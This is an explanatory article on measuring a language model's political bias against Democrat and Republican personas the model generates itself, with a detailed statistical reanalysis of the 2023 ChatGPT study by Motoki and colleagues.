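# Self-relative baselines: measuring a language model's bias against personas it generates itself

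## Bias as distance from a reference point

A self-relative baseline uses a language model's own answers as the reference point for measuring its political bias. A researcher asks the model a political question without assigning it a persona, then asks it to answer the same question as an average Democrat and again as an average Republican. If the answers given without a persona are closer to the Democrat's than to the Republican's, the researcher reports that the model leans left. Researchers applied this method to ChatGPT in 2023, and variants of it remain in use. Most of the work concerns the United States, where the two large parties are an obvious pair of personas.

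A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its numerical settings, learned from a very large body of writing, let it compute how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, given the text so far. To produce an answer, the program draws one fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This drawing, called sampling, is the main reason the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. The program divides each option's raw score z by the temperature T, and the option's probability is proportional to e^(z/T). If the only options are "agree" and "disagree", and "agree" has a raw score one unit higher, the model picks "agree" 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2.

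Researchers can ask a model the same question many times and average the answers, or they can read the probabilities it assigns to each answer. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) read the probabilities for the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements that places a respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. This method removes the random variation that comes from sampling answers, but not the influence of wording, language or the order of the options, so they also varied these across 300 versions of the prompt for each condition.

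A model's default answer is the one it gives when it has no persona to play, and a persona answer is the one it gives when the prompt tells it to respond as a given kind of person. A stance is the position that a set of answers expresses on an issue, whether or not the model has beliefs. Most of the questionnaires use forced choice, meaning that the model must pick one of the listed options and cannot decline or qualify its answer.

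### Four reference points for one question

Judging whether a model's stance is biased requires a standard to compare it with. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as "deviation from a standard", so the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. One of their examples is a self-driving car whose training data come only from Pittsburgh. The car may show no statistical bias relative to Pittsburgh's driving habits, but it does show bias relative to those of the whole United States.

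The philosopher Thomas Kelly also treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard. A review of his book *Bias* objects with the example of a referee who misunderstands one rule and makes the same wrong call against both teams. The referee departs from the rules systematically but favours neither team, and most people would call the referee incompetent rather than biased. The same objection applies to political tests of language models. Debevc and colleagues calculated that a program that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", would land 4.36 points toward the authoritarian end of a scale from −10 to +10, even though it has no political views. So a gap between a model and a reference point is evidence of political bias only if the gap depends on what the questions are about.

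Pollsters have asked Americans for years whether government should do more to solve problems or is doing too many things better left to businesses and individuals. In April 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Views of Government’s Role*, 53% of adults wanted government to do more, including 76% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans (both groups include people who lean toward the party). In an invented example, a model picks "do more" in 60% of runs by default, 90% when it plays a Democrat and 40% when it plays a Republican.

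| Reference point | Share choosing "do more" at that point | Where the invented model stands |
|---|---|---|
| The average citizen | 53% | 7 points toward the Democrats |
| Halfway between the two parties | 52% | 8 points toward the Democrats |
| Equal treatment of both sides | No figure | Unknown without a different test |
| Halfway between the model's own personas | 65% | 5 points toward the Republicans |

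The default answer is the same in every row, and the verdict still changes direction.

The average citizen has an obvious democratic appeal as a reference point, but public opinion moves. The share of Americans who would rather have a bigger government with more services was 48% in April 2024 and 51% a year later (Pew Research Center, *Americans see a role for the federal government in many domains*), then 53% in November 2025 (Pew Research Center, *Political Typology Survey*, 2026). A model that matched the public on this question in April 2024 and never changed would be five points to its right nineteen months later. It is also unclear why the average should count as neutral. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that studies often compare models with the zero point of a political test or with the spread of public opinion, although nobody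 argues that either is neutral.

The halfway point between the parties nearly coincides with the average citizen here only because the two parties have about equally many supporters. If 70% of Americans were Democrats and the views within each party stayed the same, the average would rise to about 62% while the halfway point remained at 52%. However, either party can move the halfway point by changing its views. Between 2015 and 2024, the share of Democrats who preferred a bigger government rose from 59% to 74%. If Republicans' views stayed the same, that alone would raise the halfway point by more than seven points, and a model whose answers hadn't changed would look more conservative. Stray and colleagues also look for balance between two sides, but they measure approval instead of opinion. They rule out any response that could be replaced by one that pleases one side more and the other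 no less. Of the remaining responses, they define the neutral one as the one that both sides approve of equally.

Equal treatment concerns how a model handles requests, so it gives no figure for the government question. The test is whether a model that writes a strong essay for more government will write an equally strong one for less. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes a test of this kind. It sends a model pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives and compares the depth, engagement and strength of evidence in the two responses. The 60% figure for the invented model above would not help predict how well it would do on this test. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* also scores responses to realistic user prompts instead of using questionnaires, and it does so along several axes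 of bias.

These three reference points are external standards because none of them comes from the model under test. This is true even when another language model does the grading, because people set the rule that both sides deserve the same treatment. The last row of the table is the self-relative baseline.

A self-relative baseline needs two anchors, the persona answers that mark the ends of the scale. Other kinds of grading use anchors too. In the grading instructions of *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), a grader reads a left-wing text and a right-wing text, then places a response between them on a scale from 1 to 5. A 1 means about as much left-wing bias as the left-wing anchor, a 2 means left-wing but more moderate than that anchor, and a 3 means balanced between the two. If the left-wing anchor were replaced with a more strident text, a response that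 used to earn a 1 might earn a 2.

### What makes the model's own answers attractive

The appeal of a self-relative baseline is largely practical. It needs no human data, so a researcher can use it in any country and on any topic for which a questionnaire exists or can be written. It also doesn't require access to the model's internals, and many companies only let outsiders send questions to their models and read the answers.

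*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) used self-generated reference points to test 11 models in 16 languages on 14 sociopolitical topics. For each combination of model, language and topic, the model wrote about thirty passages, some for a position, some against it and some neutral, which gave about 74,000 passages in total. The researchers converted the passages into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their content. For each combination, they fitted a simple classifier to tell the "for" passages from the "against" passages, then used it to score the neutral ones. An external standard at this scale would have required comparable human material for 224 pairings of language and topic.

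The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in the neutral point as the choice of model did. This result is hard to interpret because the method builds a separate classifier for each language. A shift in the neutral point could therefore come from the neutral passages, from the partisan passages that define the scale, or from both.

The main concern with self-relative baselines is that an error in the model can affect both the answers being measured and the persona answers they are compared against. If both shift together, the measurement may show no bias.

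Suppose a flaw in training adds ten points of support for government to everything the invented model produces. The default answer goes from 60% to 70%, the Democrat from 90% to 100% and the Republican from 40% to 50%. The default is still 30 points from the Democrat and 20 from the Republican, although the model has moved well away from the public. Now suppose instead that only the Republican persona is wrong, and the model plays Republicans as caricatures who want more government only 10% of the time. The default answer of 60% is then closer to the Democrat, so a model that seemed to lean slightly right now seems to lean left.

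Something like the shared error may be visible in real models. When Debevc and colleagues told their eight models to answer as centrists, the answers closely resembled the default ones. A researcher who used the centrist persona as the reference point would therefore have reported little or no bias. Yet the Political Compass scores of most of these models fell, on average, on the libertarian left. The centrist persona could still be the right reference point, since, as Debevc and colleagues note, there is no reason to think that the centre of the compass matches average opinion in any particular society. But the two reference points give different results, and collecting more persona answers from the same models would not show which to trust.

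### Reliability and validity

A bathroom scale that always reads 5 kg too high will show 75 kg every morning for a person who weighs 70 kg. The scale is perfectly reliable, because repeated measurements give the same result, but it lacks validity, because its readings don't match what it is supposed to measure. It still measures changes correctly, so if the person loses 2 kg, it will show a loss of 2 kg.

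Asking a model the same question many times improves only the reliability of the measurement. If the true rate of "do more" answers is 60%, the rate observed in 100 runs will typically be off by about five points, and the rate in 10,000 runs by about half a point. More runs give a more precise estimate of how a caricatured Republican persona answers, but they don't make the persona more accurate.

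Political tests can also give stable results that don't reflect any political view. Debevc and colleagues reversed the order of options and labels in their prompts so that blind guessing, or always choosing the same position on the list, would average out to the centre of the compass. In every condition, the smallest model they tested scored as a program that ignored the statements would. Such a model's position is stable and close to zero, so someone who looked only at that position could easily mistake the model for a committed moderate.

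There is no independent standard for checking a measure of an abstract quality such as intelligence or political leaning. Researchers must instead use several kinds of evidence to argue for its construct validity, the degree to which it captures what it is said to measure. For a language model's political bias, the difficulty starts with defining the construct. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, a newsletter article critical of the 2023 work on ChatGPT, argues that nobody has clearly defined what a chatbot's "opinion" refers to, and calls it a "serious limitation" to ask the model itself how Democrats and Republicans would answer. Anthropic also concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it.

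### A parallel in psychology

Psychologists have long used ipsative scores, whose units "are relative to other measurements on the same person" (*Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*). For example, some personality questionnaires present statements in blocks of three, each about a different trait, and ask people to rank them by how well they fit. The top statement earns its trait three points, the second earns two and the last earns one. Each block therefore adds six points, so everyone ends up with the same total.

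Such scores can show that someone is more agreeable than conscientious, but not that she is more agreeable than her neighbour. A person high in all three traits and a person low in all three will get identical scores if their traits come in the same order. The arithmetic also creates correlations between the scales that have nothing to do with personality. According to *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)*, the average correlation with k traits is −1/(k−1). For three traits that is −0.5, even if in reality the traits tend to go together.

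A self-relative baseline has the same limitation when researchers use it to compare models. They usually summarize each model with a position score, which is 0 when the default answer matches the left-wing persona and 1 when it matches the right-wing one. Suppose one model answers that government should do more 90% of the time as its left-wing persona, 40% as its right-wing persona, and 70% by default. For a second model, the figures are 60%, 10%, and 40%. Both models score 0.4 because each default lies two fifths of the way from the left-wing persona to the right-wing one, even though the first model usually answers that government should do more and the second usually answers that it should not.

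The parallel is inexact because a model's default and persona answers need not add up to a fixed total, so the artificial negative correlations need not arise. But in both cases each respondent is measured against its own answers, and psychologists had to use data from many respondents to get around that. They now use statistical models, known as item response theory, that estimate how people respond to each statement and use each person's rankings to place them on a common scale. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) applies this technique to language models, on the ground that simple counts of their choices do not permit valid comparisons between respondents.

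## The 2023 study that compared ChatGPT with its own Democrat and Republican

*More human than human* brought self-relative baselines to public attention when it appeared online in the journal *Public Choice* in 2023 and the Washington Post and Forbes covered it. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) reported that ChatGPT has a "significant and systematic political bias" toward the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and the Labour Party in the United Kingdom. All the political answers in their data came from a language model. They did not survey any Democrats or Republicans, or compare the partisan personas with existing surveys.

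### From 62 statements to a correlation

The questionnaire was the Political Compass Test, whose 62 statements include "The freer the market, the freer the people" and "The rich are too highly taxed". Motoki and colleagues scored each answer from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 3 for "strongly agree". The scale has no midpoint, so the model had to take a side on every statement.

In a single prompt, Motoki and colleagues listed the statements and asked the model to give, for each one, its own choice, an average Democrat's choice and an average Republican's choice, without explanation. They call this impersonation, although they asked the model to predict partisans' answers rather than to answer as a partisan. Because the same prompt covered all three choices, the model gave its default answers in response to a prompt that named both parties.

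The researchers ran the questionnaire 100 times, shuffling the statements each time so that none always came early or late. The answers varied a good deal. For example, on whether globalisation should serve humanity more than corporations, the default answers ranged from 0 to 3 and averaged 1.78. To deal with this variation, the researchers used bootstrapping. For each statement and persona, they drew 100 answers at random from the 100 collected, putting each one back after drawing it, and averaged them. They repeated this 1,000 times. The spread of the 1,000 averages shows how much the average could vary by chance, but their overall average is almost the same as that of the original 100 answers, so bootstrapping adds no new information about the model.

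This left 62 average answers for the default, 62 for the Democrat and 62 for the Republican. For each persona, the researchers then fitted a straight line through the 62 pairs of averages:

default answer = β₀ + β₁ × persona answer + error

The slope, β₁, shows how much the default answer rises when the persona's answer rises by one point. The constant, β₀, is the line's value when the persona's answer is 0. The correlation measures how closely the pairs of answers follow a line, from −1 (the default agrees most where the persona agrees least) to 1 (the two rise and fall together). The last column below is the average gap between the two answers to a statement, calculated from the published averages.

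| Persona | Slope | Constant | Correlation with the default | Average gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Democrat | 0.838 | 0.123 | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| Radical Democrat | 0.601 | 0.478 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Average Republican | −0.193 | 1.679 | −0.12 | 0.65 |
| Radical Republican | −0.916 | 2.793 | −0.86 | 0.97 |

The Democrat's answers account for about 92% of the variation in the default answers across statements, and the Republican's for about 1%. The Republican slope of −0.193 is too small to distinguish from zero.

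The constant is the default answer that the line predicts for a statement with which the persona strongly disagrees. Motoki and colleagues mistakenly interpret it as the average disagreement between the two sets of answers, and they describe the 2.793 for the radical Republican as almost the extreme of the scale. The actual gap between the default and the radical Republican averages just under one point. The main finding still holds, because the default is much closer to the average Democrat than to the average Republican.

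The Republican persona looks odd. Its answers varied only about half as much from one statement to the next as the Democrat's did (calculated by dividing each correlation by its slope), and it sat nearer the centre of the compass chart. Average Republicans may hold a mixture of views, or the model may have reproduced their views less sharply. The answers to the statement that the rich are too highly taxed suggest the second explanation. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to define an average Democrat, it included support for higher taxes on the wealthy. Yet the Republican persona rejected the statement more firmly than the Democrat did, with an average answer of 1.06 compared with 1.50.

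### What the checks can rule out

The radical personas served as a dose-response test, an idea from medicine, where a larger dose of a drug that works should usually have a larger effect. The results were mostly as expected. The default was further from each radical persona than from the average one on the same side, and its correlation with the Republican fell from −0.12 for the average persona to −0.86 for the radical one. This rules out that the model ignored the instruction or could not tell moderate partisans from extreme ones. It doesn't show that either kind of persona is accurate, because a model would also pass the test if it gave the average Republican a real radical's views and the radical Republican even more extreme ones. On taxing the rich, the radicals were in the expected order, with 0.90 for the Democrat and 1.76 for the Republican, while the average personas were in the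 reverse order.

For a placebo test, the researchers asked ChatGPT to write 62 politically neutral questions (the published list has 60) and checked by hand that the answers did not depend on political views. On these questions, both personas' answers correlated strongly with the default answers. This rules out a serious flaw, that the word "Republican" pushes answers away from the default whatever the subject.

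AI Snake Oil criticized the researchers for letting the model write the neutral questions instead of taking them from an external list. Some of the questions are not obviously neutral, such as whether people would rather use public transportation than drive. Others are truisms, such as whether people prefer a comfortable bed to a hard floor. They also ask what people in general prefer, so a Democrat and a Republican could give the same answer even if their own tastes differed. This made the test easy to pass. The test also doesn't measure whether the personas exaggerate the differences between the parties on subjects that divide them.

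The researchers then repeated the main test with personas from two other countries. ChatGPT's default answers had a correlation of 0.97 with its answers as a Lula supporter in Brazil and 0.98 with its answers as a Labour supporter in the UK. The right-wing personas in both countries correlated more negatively with the default than the American Republican had. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on something peculiar to the American party names, such as the prompt's use of "democrat" in lower case, which can mean any supporter of democracy.

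The default averages should have been the same in all three countries, apart from chance, because the default answer has no persona and the statements did not change. Most of them moved by less than 0.2 points between the American and British runs. But the average for "The freer the market, the freer the people" was 1.62 when the model also answered for Democrats and Republicans, and 1.10 when it also answered for Labour and Conservative supporters, which is a change from leaning toward agreement to leaning toward disagreement. With 100 answers in each run, chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The most likely cause is that the names of the personas affected the default answers. Motoki and colleagues mention slight differences between the runs as a reason for bootstrapping, but resampling the answers from one run can't correct for an influence present throughout that run.

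They also tried the 36-statement IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test and a version of the Political Compass with answers from 0 to 10, and report similar overall results from both. The personas' answers to individual statements were less consistent. For the statement "Our race has many superior qualities, compared with other races", the default answer stayed about a tenth of the way up the scale in both Political Compass formats. The Republican persona averaged 0.70 out of 3 in one and 7.03 out of 10 in the other, so it switched from disagreeing to agreeing. Real Republicans would be unlikely to switch their answer because of a change in the scale.

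### The soldier who answered like a Democrat

The last check, on professions, was the only one that used political facts from outside the model. The researchers had the model answer as an economist, a journalist, a professor, a government employee, a businessman and a member of the military. They looked up which party people in each profession lean toward, then tested whether the professional persona's answers correlated more strongly with those of that party's persona.

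The economist, professor and government employee personas answered more like the Democrat, as expected. So did the journalist, but its correlation of 0.94 with the Democrat surprised the researchers. In the survey they cite, 44% of American journalists called themselves "middle of the road", 39% leaned left and 13% leaned right. The businessman was closer to the Republican, though by less than the researchers had expected. The military persona was closer to the Democrat, contrary to expectation, but the benchmark for the military shows only a modest Republican lean. It includes a 2009 Gallup analysis in which 34% of veterans and serving personnel were Republicans and 29% were Democrats.

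Motoki and colleagues take these mismatches as "further evidence that ChatGPT presents a Democrat bias". On this reading, the model's own leaning affects its answers even when it impersonates people who don't share it. That may be right, but the mismatches could equally be evidence that the personas are inaccurate. If the leaning affects the soldier persona, it could also affect the Republican persona, which is one of the two anchors in the main test. The check also compares one persona with another, so an accurate soldier and an inaccurate Republican could produce the same mismatch.

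A defender of the study could reasonably reply that the Republican prompt names the party, while the soldier prompt leaves the model to infer politics from a job. A model might fail at this harder task and still succeed at the easier one. But a defender who argues this way can no longer claim that the results for professions support the main test.

An inaccurate Republican persona could distort the result in either direction. The study would understate the model's bias if the persona shared the model's leaning, and overstate it if the persona were a caricature. To find out the direction, researchers would have to put the same statements to real Republicans.

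### Reasons for trusting the personas and the questionnaire

Motoki and colleagues relied on earlier research to support the premise that a language model can answer for other people, above all *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022). That study used GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to simulate thousands of participants in American surveys. Each simulated respondent had a first-person backstory that gave a real participant's race, gender, age, ideology, party, church attendance and other characteristics. For the 2016 election, the model's average probability of a vote for Donald Trump was 43%, while 48% of the real participants reported voting for him. Its prediction matched the individual's reported vote in 87% of cases. The match rate was 97% for strong partisans and 62% for people who leaned toward neither party.

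These good results come from a different task. Predicting that a strong Republican voted for the Republican candidate is easier than predicting what an average Republican thinks about abstract art or the rehabilitation of criminals, both topics on the Political Compass. The backstories also contained far more information than the words "average republican". Argyle and colleagues say that before relying on simulated respondents, researchers must check how faithfully the model reproduces the groups being studied on the topic being studied. The 2023 study checked that ChatGPT could define the two parties' supporters and that the simulated supporters' answers fell on the expected sides of the compass's economic axis, but it did not compare those answers with real partisans' answers.

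The other works they cite have less to do with party politics. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) tried to reproduce four classic findings with simulated participants. They succeeded with a bargaining game, sentences that mislead readers about their grammar, and Milgram's obedience experiment. In the fourth experiment, on the wisdom of crowds, some models (including ChatGPT) produced a "hyper-accuracy distortion", meaning that the simulated people's answers were unrealistically accurate. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) ran economic experiments on models and got results qualitatively similar to those of the original human studies.

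Motoki and colleagues infer from this literature that ChatGPT can probably handle "a relatively simple persona like Democrat or Republican". But a persona that is simple to describe isn't necessarily simple to reproduce. An average Democrat is a summary of tens of millions of people who disagree with one another, so a model could get the party's best-known positions right and still get the average wrong.

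In response to doubts about the Political Compass, Motoki and colleagues argue that their method doesn't need the evidence of validity and reliability that psychologists normally want for a questionnaire, because each statement serves as its own control. The model responds to the same statement in all three roles, and the main analysis compares those responses directly, without the compass's scoring formula. They say it is enough that the answers depend on political beliefs.

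The argument works well against complaints about the formula, but not against complaints about the choice of statements. Every statement counts equally in the regression, including those on which the personas barely differ. For "Some people are naturally unlucky", the averages were 1.59 for the default, 1.60 for the Democrat and 1.53 for the Republican. The three were just as close on what sounds like a much more political question, whether people who refuse work should lose society's support. If the questionnaire had ten more statements like these and ten fewer about sex and religion, the correlations would probably change even if the model and the parties stayed the same.

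### The model that answered the questions

AI Snake Oil raised a more basic objection, that the researchers did not test ChatGPT. Their article refers to ChatGPT throughout, but the model that answered the questionnaire was text-davinci-003, which is named only in the online appendix. They justify the choice there by citing OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as based on the GPT-3.5 series, which includes text-davinci-003.

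Both sides have the facts right. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, from March 2023, identifies a different model, gpt-3.5-turbo, as "the same model used in the ChatGPT product". But text-davinci-003 was closely related to it. Microsoft's *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?* reproduces OpenAI's list of the GPT-3.5 series, which includes text-davinci-003, and adds that OpenAI made ChatGPT by further training a model from that series. The researchers also had little opportunity to test ChatGPT's own model, since OpenAI opened it to outside programs in the same month that they submitted their article. They could still have named the model they used in the title or the abstract. Further training can change how a model responds to political questions, so a result for one model in a series may not hold for another.

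The appendix also explains that the researchers used a sampling temperature of 0.7, partly because OpenAI's sample code did and partly because ChatGPT gave that figure when they asked about its configuration. ChatGPT's account of itself was unreliable, since in two consecutive answers it gave its size as 774 million parameters and then 175 billion.

In *Diminished diversity‑of‑thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) reran 14 psychology studies with text-davinci-003 in place of human participants. They could analyse only eight, and the model reproduced the original result in three of those. In the six they could not analyse, the model gave nearly the same answer in run after run to questions on which people differ, including questions about political orientation. They did not test Democrat and Republican personas, so their findings don't refute the 2023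 study. The findings do make it harder to assume that success with GPT-3 carries over to text-davinci-003.

The design of the prompt may matter more than the choice of model. According to Birchtree's *Figuring out how to report on the fundamental chaos of LLMs*, a critic named Fraser found the same leaning in ChatGPT itself, but only when the prompt named the Democrat before the Republican. AI Snake Oil adds that ChatGPT often declined to give an opinion when asked directly, which the study's prompt did not allow.

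Nobody can now repeat the study on the original model, because OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003 on January 4, 2024, as announced in its *GPT-4 API general availability*. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) used GPT-4 for their follow-up. The broad conclusion about ChatGPT may nonetheless be right. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) describes a Washington Post analysis in which ChatGPT frequently presented left-leaning arguments and Google's Gemini overwhelmingly offered both sides. But that analysis covers much later products and can't show whether the 2023 method was sound.

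### The argument in four premises

The study's evidence is that the model's default answers resemble those of its Democrat persona much more than those of its Republican persona. To get from there to the conclusion that the model is biased toward real Democrats, the argument needs four premises:

1. **The score locates the default between the parties.** A high correlation with one persona and a low correlation with the other must mean that the default's positions are closer to the first party's, and there must be some score that would count as neutral.
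2. **The personas match real partisans.** The answers that the model gives for an average Democrat and an average Republican must be close to the answers that those people would give.
3. **Asking for personas does not disturb the answers.** The model must give the same default answer whether or not the prompt also mentions the parties, and each persona's answers must not depend on what else is in the prompt.
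4. **The default answer is a stable property of the model.** The model must take much the same positions when the wording or the answer format changes, and when it is free to qualify its answer or decline to give one.

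## What the score means: zero point, unit and neutrality

The first premise is that the score shows where the model's default answers fall between the two parties. Motoki and colleagues published the average answers to all 62 statements, so anyone can check the arithmetic. Recalculating from those averages shows that the default answers were close to the Democrat persona's, but that the correlations are poor evidence of this. The recalculation doesn't settle whether a point halfway between the parties would have been neutral.

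### A unit that changes from model to model

The position score places the default answer on a line between the two personas:

p = (x − L) / (R − L)

Here x is the default answer, L is the left-wing persona's answer and R is the right-wing persona's. A default answer halfway between L and R scores 0.5, and one outside the range from L to R scores below 0 or above 1.

One of the 62 statements is that a same-sex couple in a stable relationship should not be excluded from adopting. In the American run, the default averaged 1.95 out of 3, the Democrat 2.29 and the Republican 1.16. The default was therefore 0.34 points from the Democrat, and the two personas were 1.13 points apart, which gives a score of 0.30. In the British run, the default was almost the same, at 2.00, but the Labour persona averaged 2.05 and the Conservative 1.05, so the score was 0.05. Most of the fall in the score came from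 the left-wing anchor's lower average.

The unit of p is the distance between one model's two personas on one set of questions. Suppose every answer changes from x to a + bx, where a shifts all the answers and b stretches or compresses them. The score becomes

((a + bx) − (a + bL)) / ((a + bR) − (a + bL)) = b(x − L) / b(R − L) = p

Both a and b cancel. The score stays the same if a model becomes more agreeable in all three roles, or if its three sets of answers all move closer together, so two models with different stances can have the same score. Differences in scores are also hard to compare across models, because a change of 0.1 means five percentage points in a model whose personas are 50 points apart but only one point in a model whose personas are 10 points apart.

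The score becomes unstable when the personas nearly agree. On whether abstract art that doesn't represent anything should count as art, the default averaged 0.95, the Democrat 1.20 and the Republican 1.21. All three lean the same way and lie within about a quarter of a point of one another. But the personas are only 0.01 points apart, so the score is −25. With 100 answers per persona, chance could easily have made the gap 0.1 in either direction. If the Democrat had averaged 0.1 higher than the Republican, the score would have been about 2.5.

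One such statement can distort an average. The mean of the 62 individual scores is −0.28, which would put the default well to the left of the Democrat. Without the statement about abstract art, the mean is 0.13. Adding up the distances before dividing is safer. The personas are 45.5 points apart in total over the 62 statements, and the default moves a net 5.3 points from the Democrat toward the Republican, which gives a score of 0.12. Fitting a single value of p to all the answers by least squares gives 0.15, because least squares puts more weight on the statements that divide the personas most.

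Political scientists have argued about a similar problem in Wordscores, a method that Laver, Benoit and Garry introduced in 2003 to place political texts on a scale. Researchers assign positions to a few reference texts, and the method scores new texts by comparing their words with those of the reference texts. The raw scores then need rescaling. Martin and Vanberg objected that the results of the original rescaling depend on which new texts the researcher includes, and that it doesn't return the reference texts to their assigned positions. Benoit and Laver respond to both criticisms in *Compared to what?*. In *Reply to Benoit and Laver*, Martin and Vanberg call the comparison between reference texts and new texts the central issue.

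The position score avoids both faults because it uses one default at a time and always puts the personas at 0 and 1. But Wordscores users can take the positions of their reference texts from outside evidence, such as expert surveys, whereas the 0 and 1 in a self-relative baseline only label whatever the model produced.

### Why a central model would still resemble the Democrat

Motoki and colleagues used correlations and regression slopes instead of a position score. They expected an unbiased model's default answers to align with neither persona, giving a slope β₁ of zero for both. A model whose default answers were exactly halfway between its personas' answers on every statement would almost never pass this test.

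To see why, let s_L and s_R be the spreads (standard deviations) of the two personas' answers across the statements, and let r be the correlation between the personas. The central model's answer to each statement is M = (L + R)/2, and s_M is its spread. The covariance of M and L, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is the average of L's covariance with itself and its covariance with R:

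cov(M, L) = (s_L² + r s_L s_R) / 2

A correlation is a covariance divided by both spreads, so

corr(M, L) = (s_L + r s_R) / (2 s_M)

corr(M, R) = (s_R + r s_L) / (2 s_M)

where s_M = ½ √(s_L² + s_R² + 2 r s_L s_R). Subtracting the second correlation from the first gives

corr(M, L) − corr(M, R) = (s_L − s_R)(1 − r) / (2 s_M)

Unless the personas are perfectly correlated, 1 − r is positive, so the sign depends only on which spread is larger. An exactly central model therefore always correlates more with the persona whose answers vary more from statement to statement. That persona has more influence on which statements get high or low midpoints.

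Both slopes can be zero only if r is −1 and the spreads are equal. The personas are then mirror images, and the central model gives the same answer to every statement. A program that ignored the statements and answered at random would also tend to pass the test. In the study's placebo results, the default correlated strongly with both personas on politically neutral questions, which doesn't fit the test, but the researchers took this as support for their method.

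The study's published figures show the size of the effect. The Republican persona's spread was about 0.54 times the Democratic persona's. Motoki and colleagues don't report the correlation between the two personas, but calculating it from the 62 pairs of averages gives −0.31.

The table uses these figures to compare two hypothetical defaults with the real one. The first is halfway between the personas on every statement, and the second is 60% of the way from the Democrat to the Republican.

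| | Exactly halfway | 60% of the way to the Republican | The study's default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the Democrat | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Correlation with the Republican | 0.23 | 0.46 | −0.12 |
| Slope on the Democrat | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Average gap to the Democrat, in points | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Average gap to the Republican, in points | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.65 |

A perfectly central model would have had a correlation of 0.85 with the Democrat and 0.23 with the Republican, so a reader of the study would probably have called it biased toward the Democrats. The model in the middle column is closer to the Republican on every statement where the personas differ, but it still correlates more with the Democrat. The two correlations are equal only at p = s_L/(s_L + s_R), which is 0.65 here.

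The observed correlations of 0.96 and −0.12 differ more than a central model's would, but they don't measure how far apart the answers are. If every default answer moved halfway toward the default's overall average, both correlations would stay the same, but the slope on the Democrat would fall from 0.84 to 0.42, which is also the central model's slope. The observed slope is therefore better evidence that the default followed the Democrat closely.

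The gaps between the default's answers and each persona's are the most direct evidence. The default was nearer to the Democrat than to the Republican on 58 of the 62 statements, although on a few of these the difference is small enough to be due to chance. One of the four exceptions is the statement that the rich are too highly taxed. Rejecting it is usually a left-wing answer, and the default rejected it more firmly than either persona. But the Democrat persona rejected it less firmly than the Republican, so the default scores 1.18, to the right of the Republican.

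The regression constant, which Motoki and colleagues mistook for average disagreement, doesn't measure distance either. It equals the average default answer minus the slope times the average persona answer. Identical answers give a constant of 0 and answers at opposite ends of the scale give 3, but answers that are close together can also give 3. If a persona answers 1 to half the statements and 2 to the rest, and the default does the reverse, the slope is −1 and the constant is 3, although the two answers to each statement differ by only one point.

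The constant also depends on how the researcher numbers the options. If 0 stood for "strongly agree" and 3 for "strongly disagree", the constant for the Democrat would rise from 0.123 to 0.363, even with the same answers. The slope, the correlation and the gaps would stay the same.

### Errors that more answers cannot remove

An average of many answers can be wrong because of chance or because something pushes all the answers in the same direction. If σ is the spread of single answers, n is the number of answers and b is the systematic error, the expected squared error of the average is

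b² + σ²/n

Only the second term depends on n. With a spread of 0.7 points and a systematic error of 0.3, the typical error is about 0.76 points for one answer, 0.31 for 100 answers and 0.30 for 10,000.

A hypothetical error in one of the study's anchors shows how much a position score can change when a persona misrepresents its group. For the statement in favour of the principle "From each according to his ability, to each according to his need", the default averaged 1.87, the Democrat 2.35 and the Republican 1.01, which gives a score of 0.36. The Republican's 100 answers had a spread of 0.52, so chance would typically move their average by about 0.05 and the score by 0.01 to 0.02. If real Republicans would average 1.51, using that anchor would raise the score to 0.57 and put the default nearer to the Republicans than to the Democrat. Another 10,000 answers from the same persona would not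 reveal the error, because they would still average about 1.01.

The study's statistical tests don't allow for this kind of error. The slope on the Democrat looks very precise, with a standard error of about 0.024 (the slope divided by its reported t statistic). But the standard error reflects how far the 62 points scatter around the line, and the points could lie just as close to the line if the Democrat persona were wrong in the same direction on many statements.

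Some errors are systematic only because the researcher used a single prompt. Debevc and colleagues split the variation in a model's compass position into two parts, one from the model's uncertainty about its answer to a given prompt and one from changes to the prompt. Repeating the same prompt averages out only the first part. Varying the wording, the language and the order of the options can average out much of the second as well. But if a persona is a caricature in every wording, averaging over wordings won't correct it.

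Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem either. Debevc and colleagues found that at low temperatures, a model's answers to the same prompt varied less, but small changes to the prompt moved the results more. For the larger models, the total variation stayed about the same. A model that gives the same answer 100 times at temperature zero may give a different one when the researcher changes a few words.

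### Is halfway between two parties neutral?

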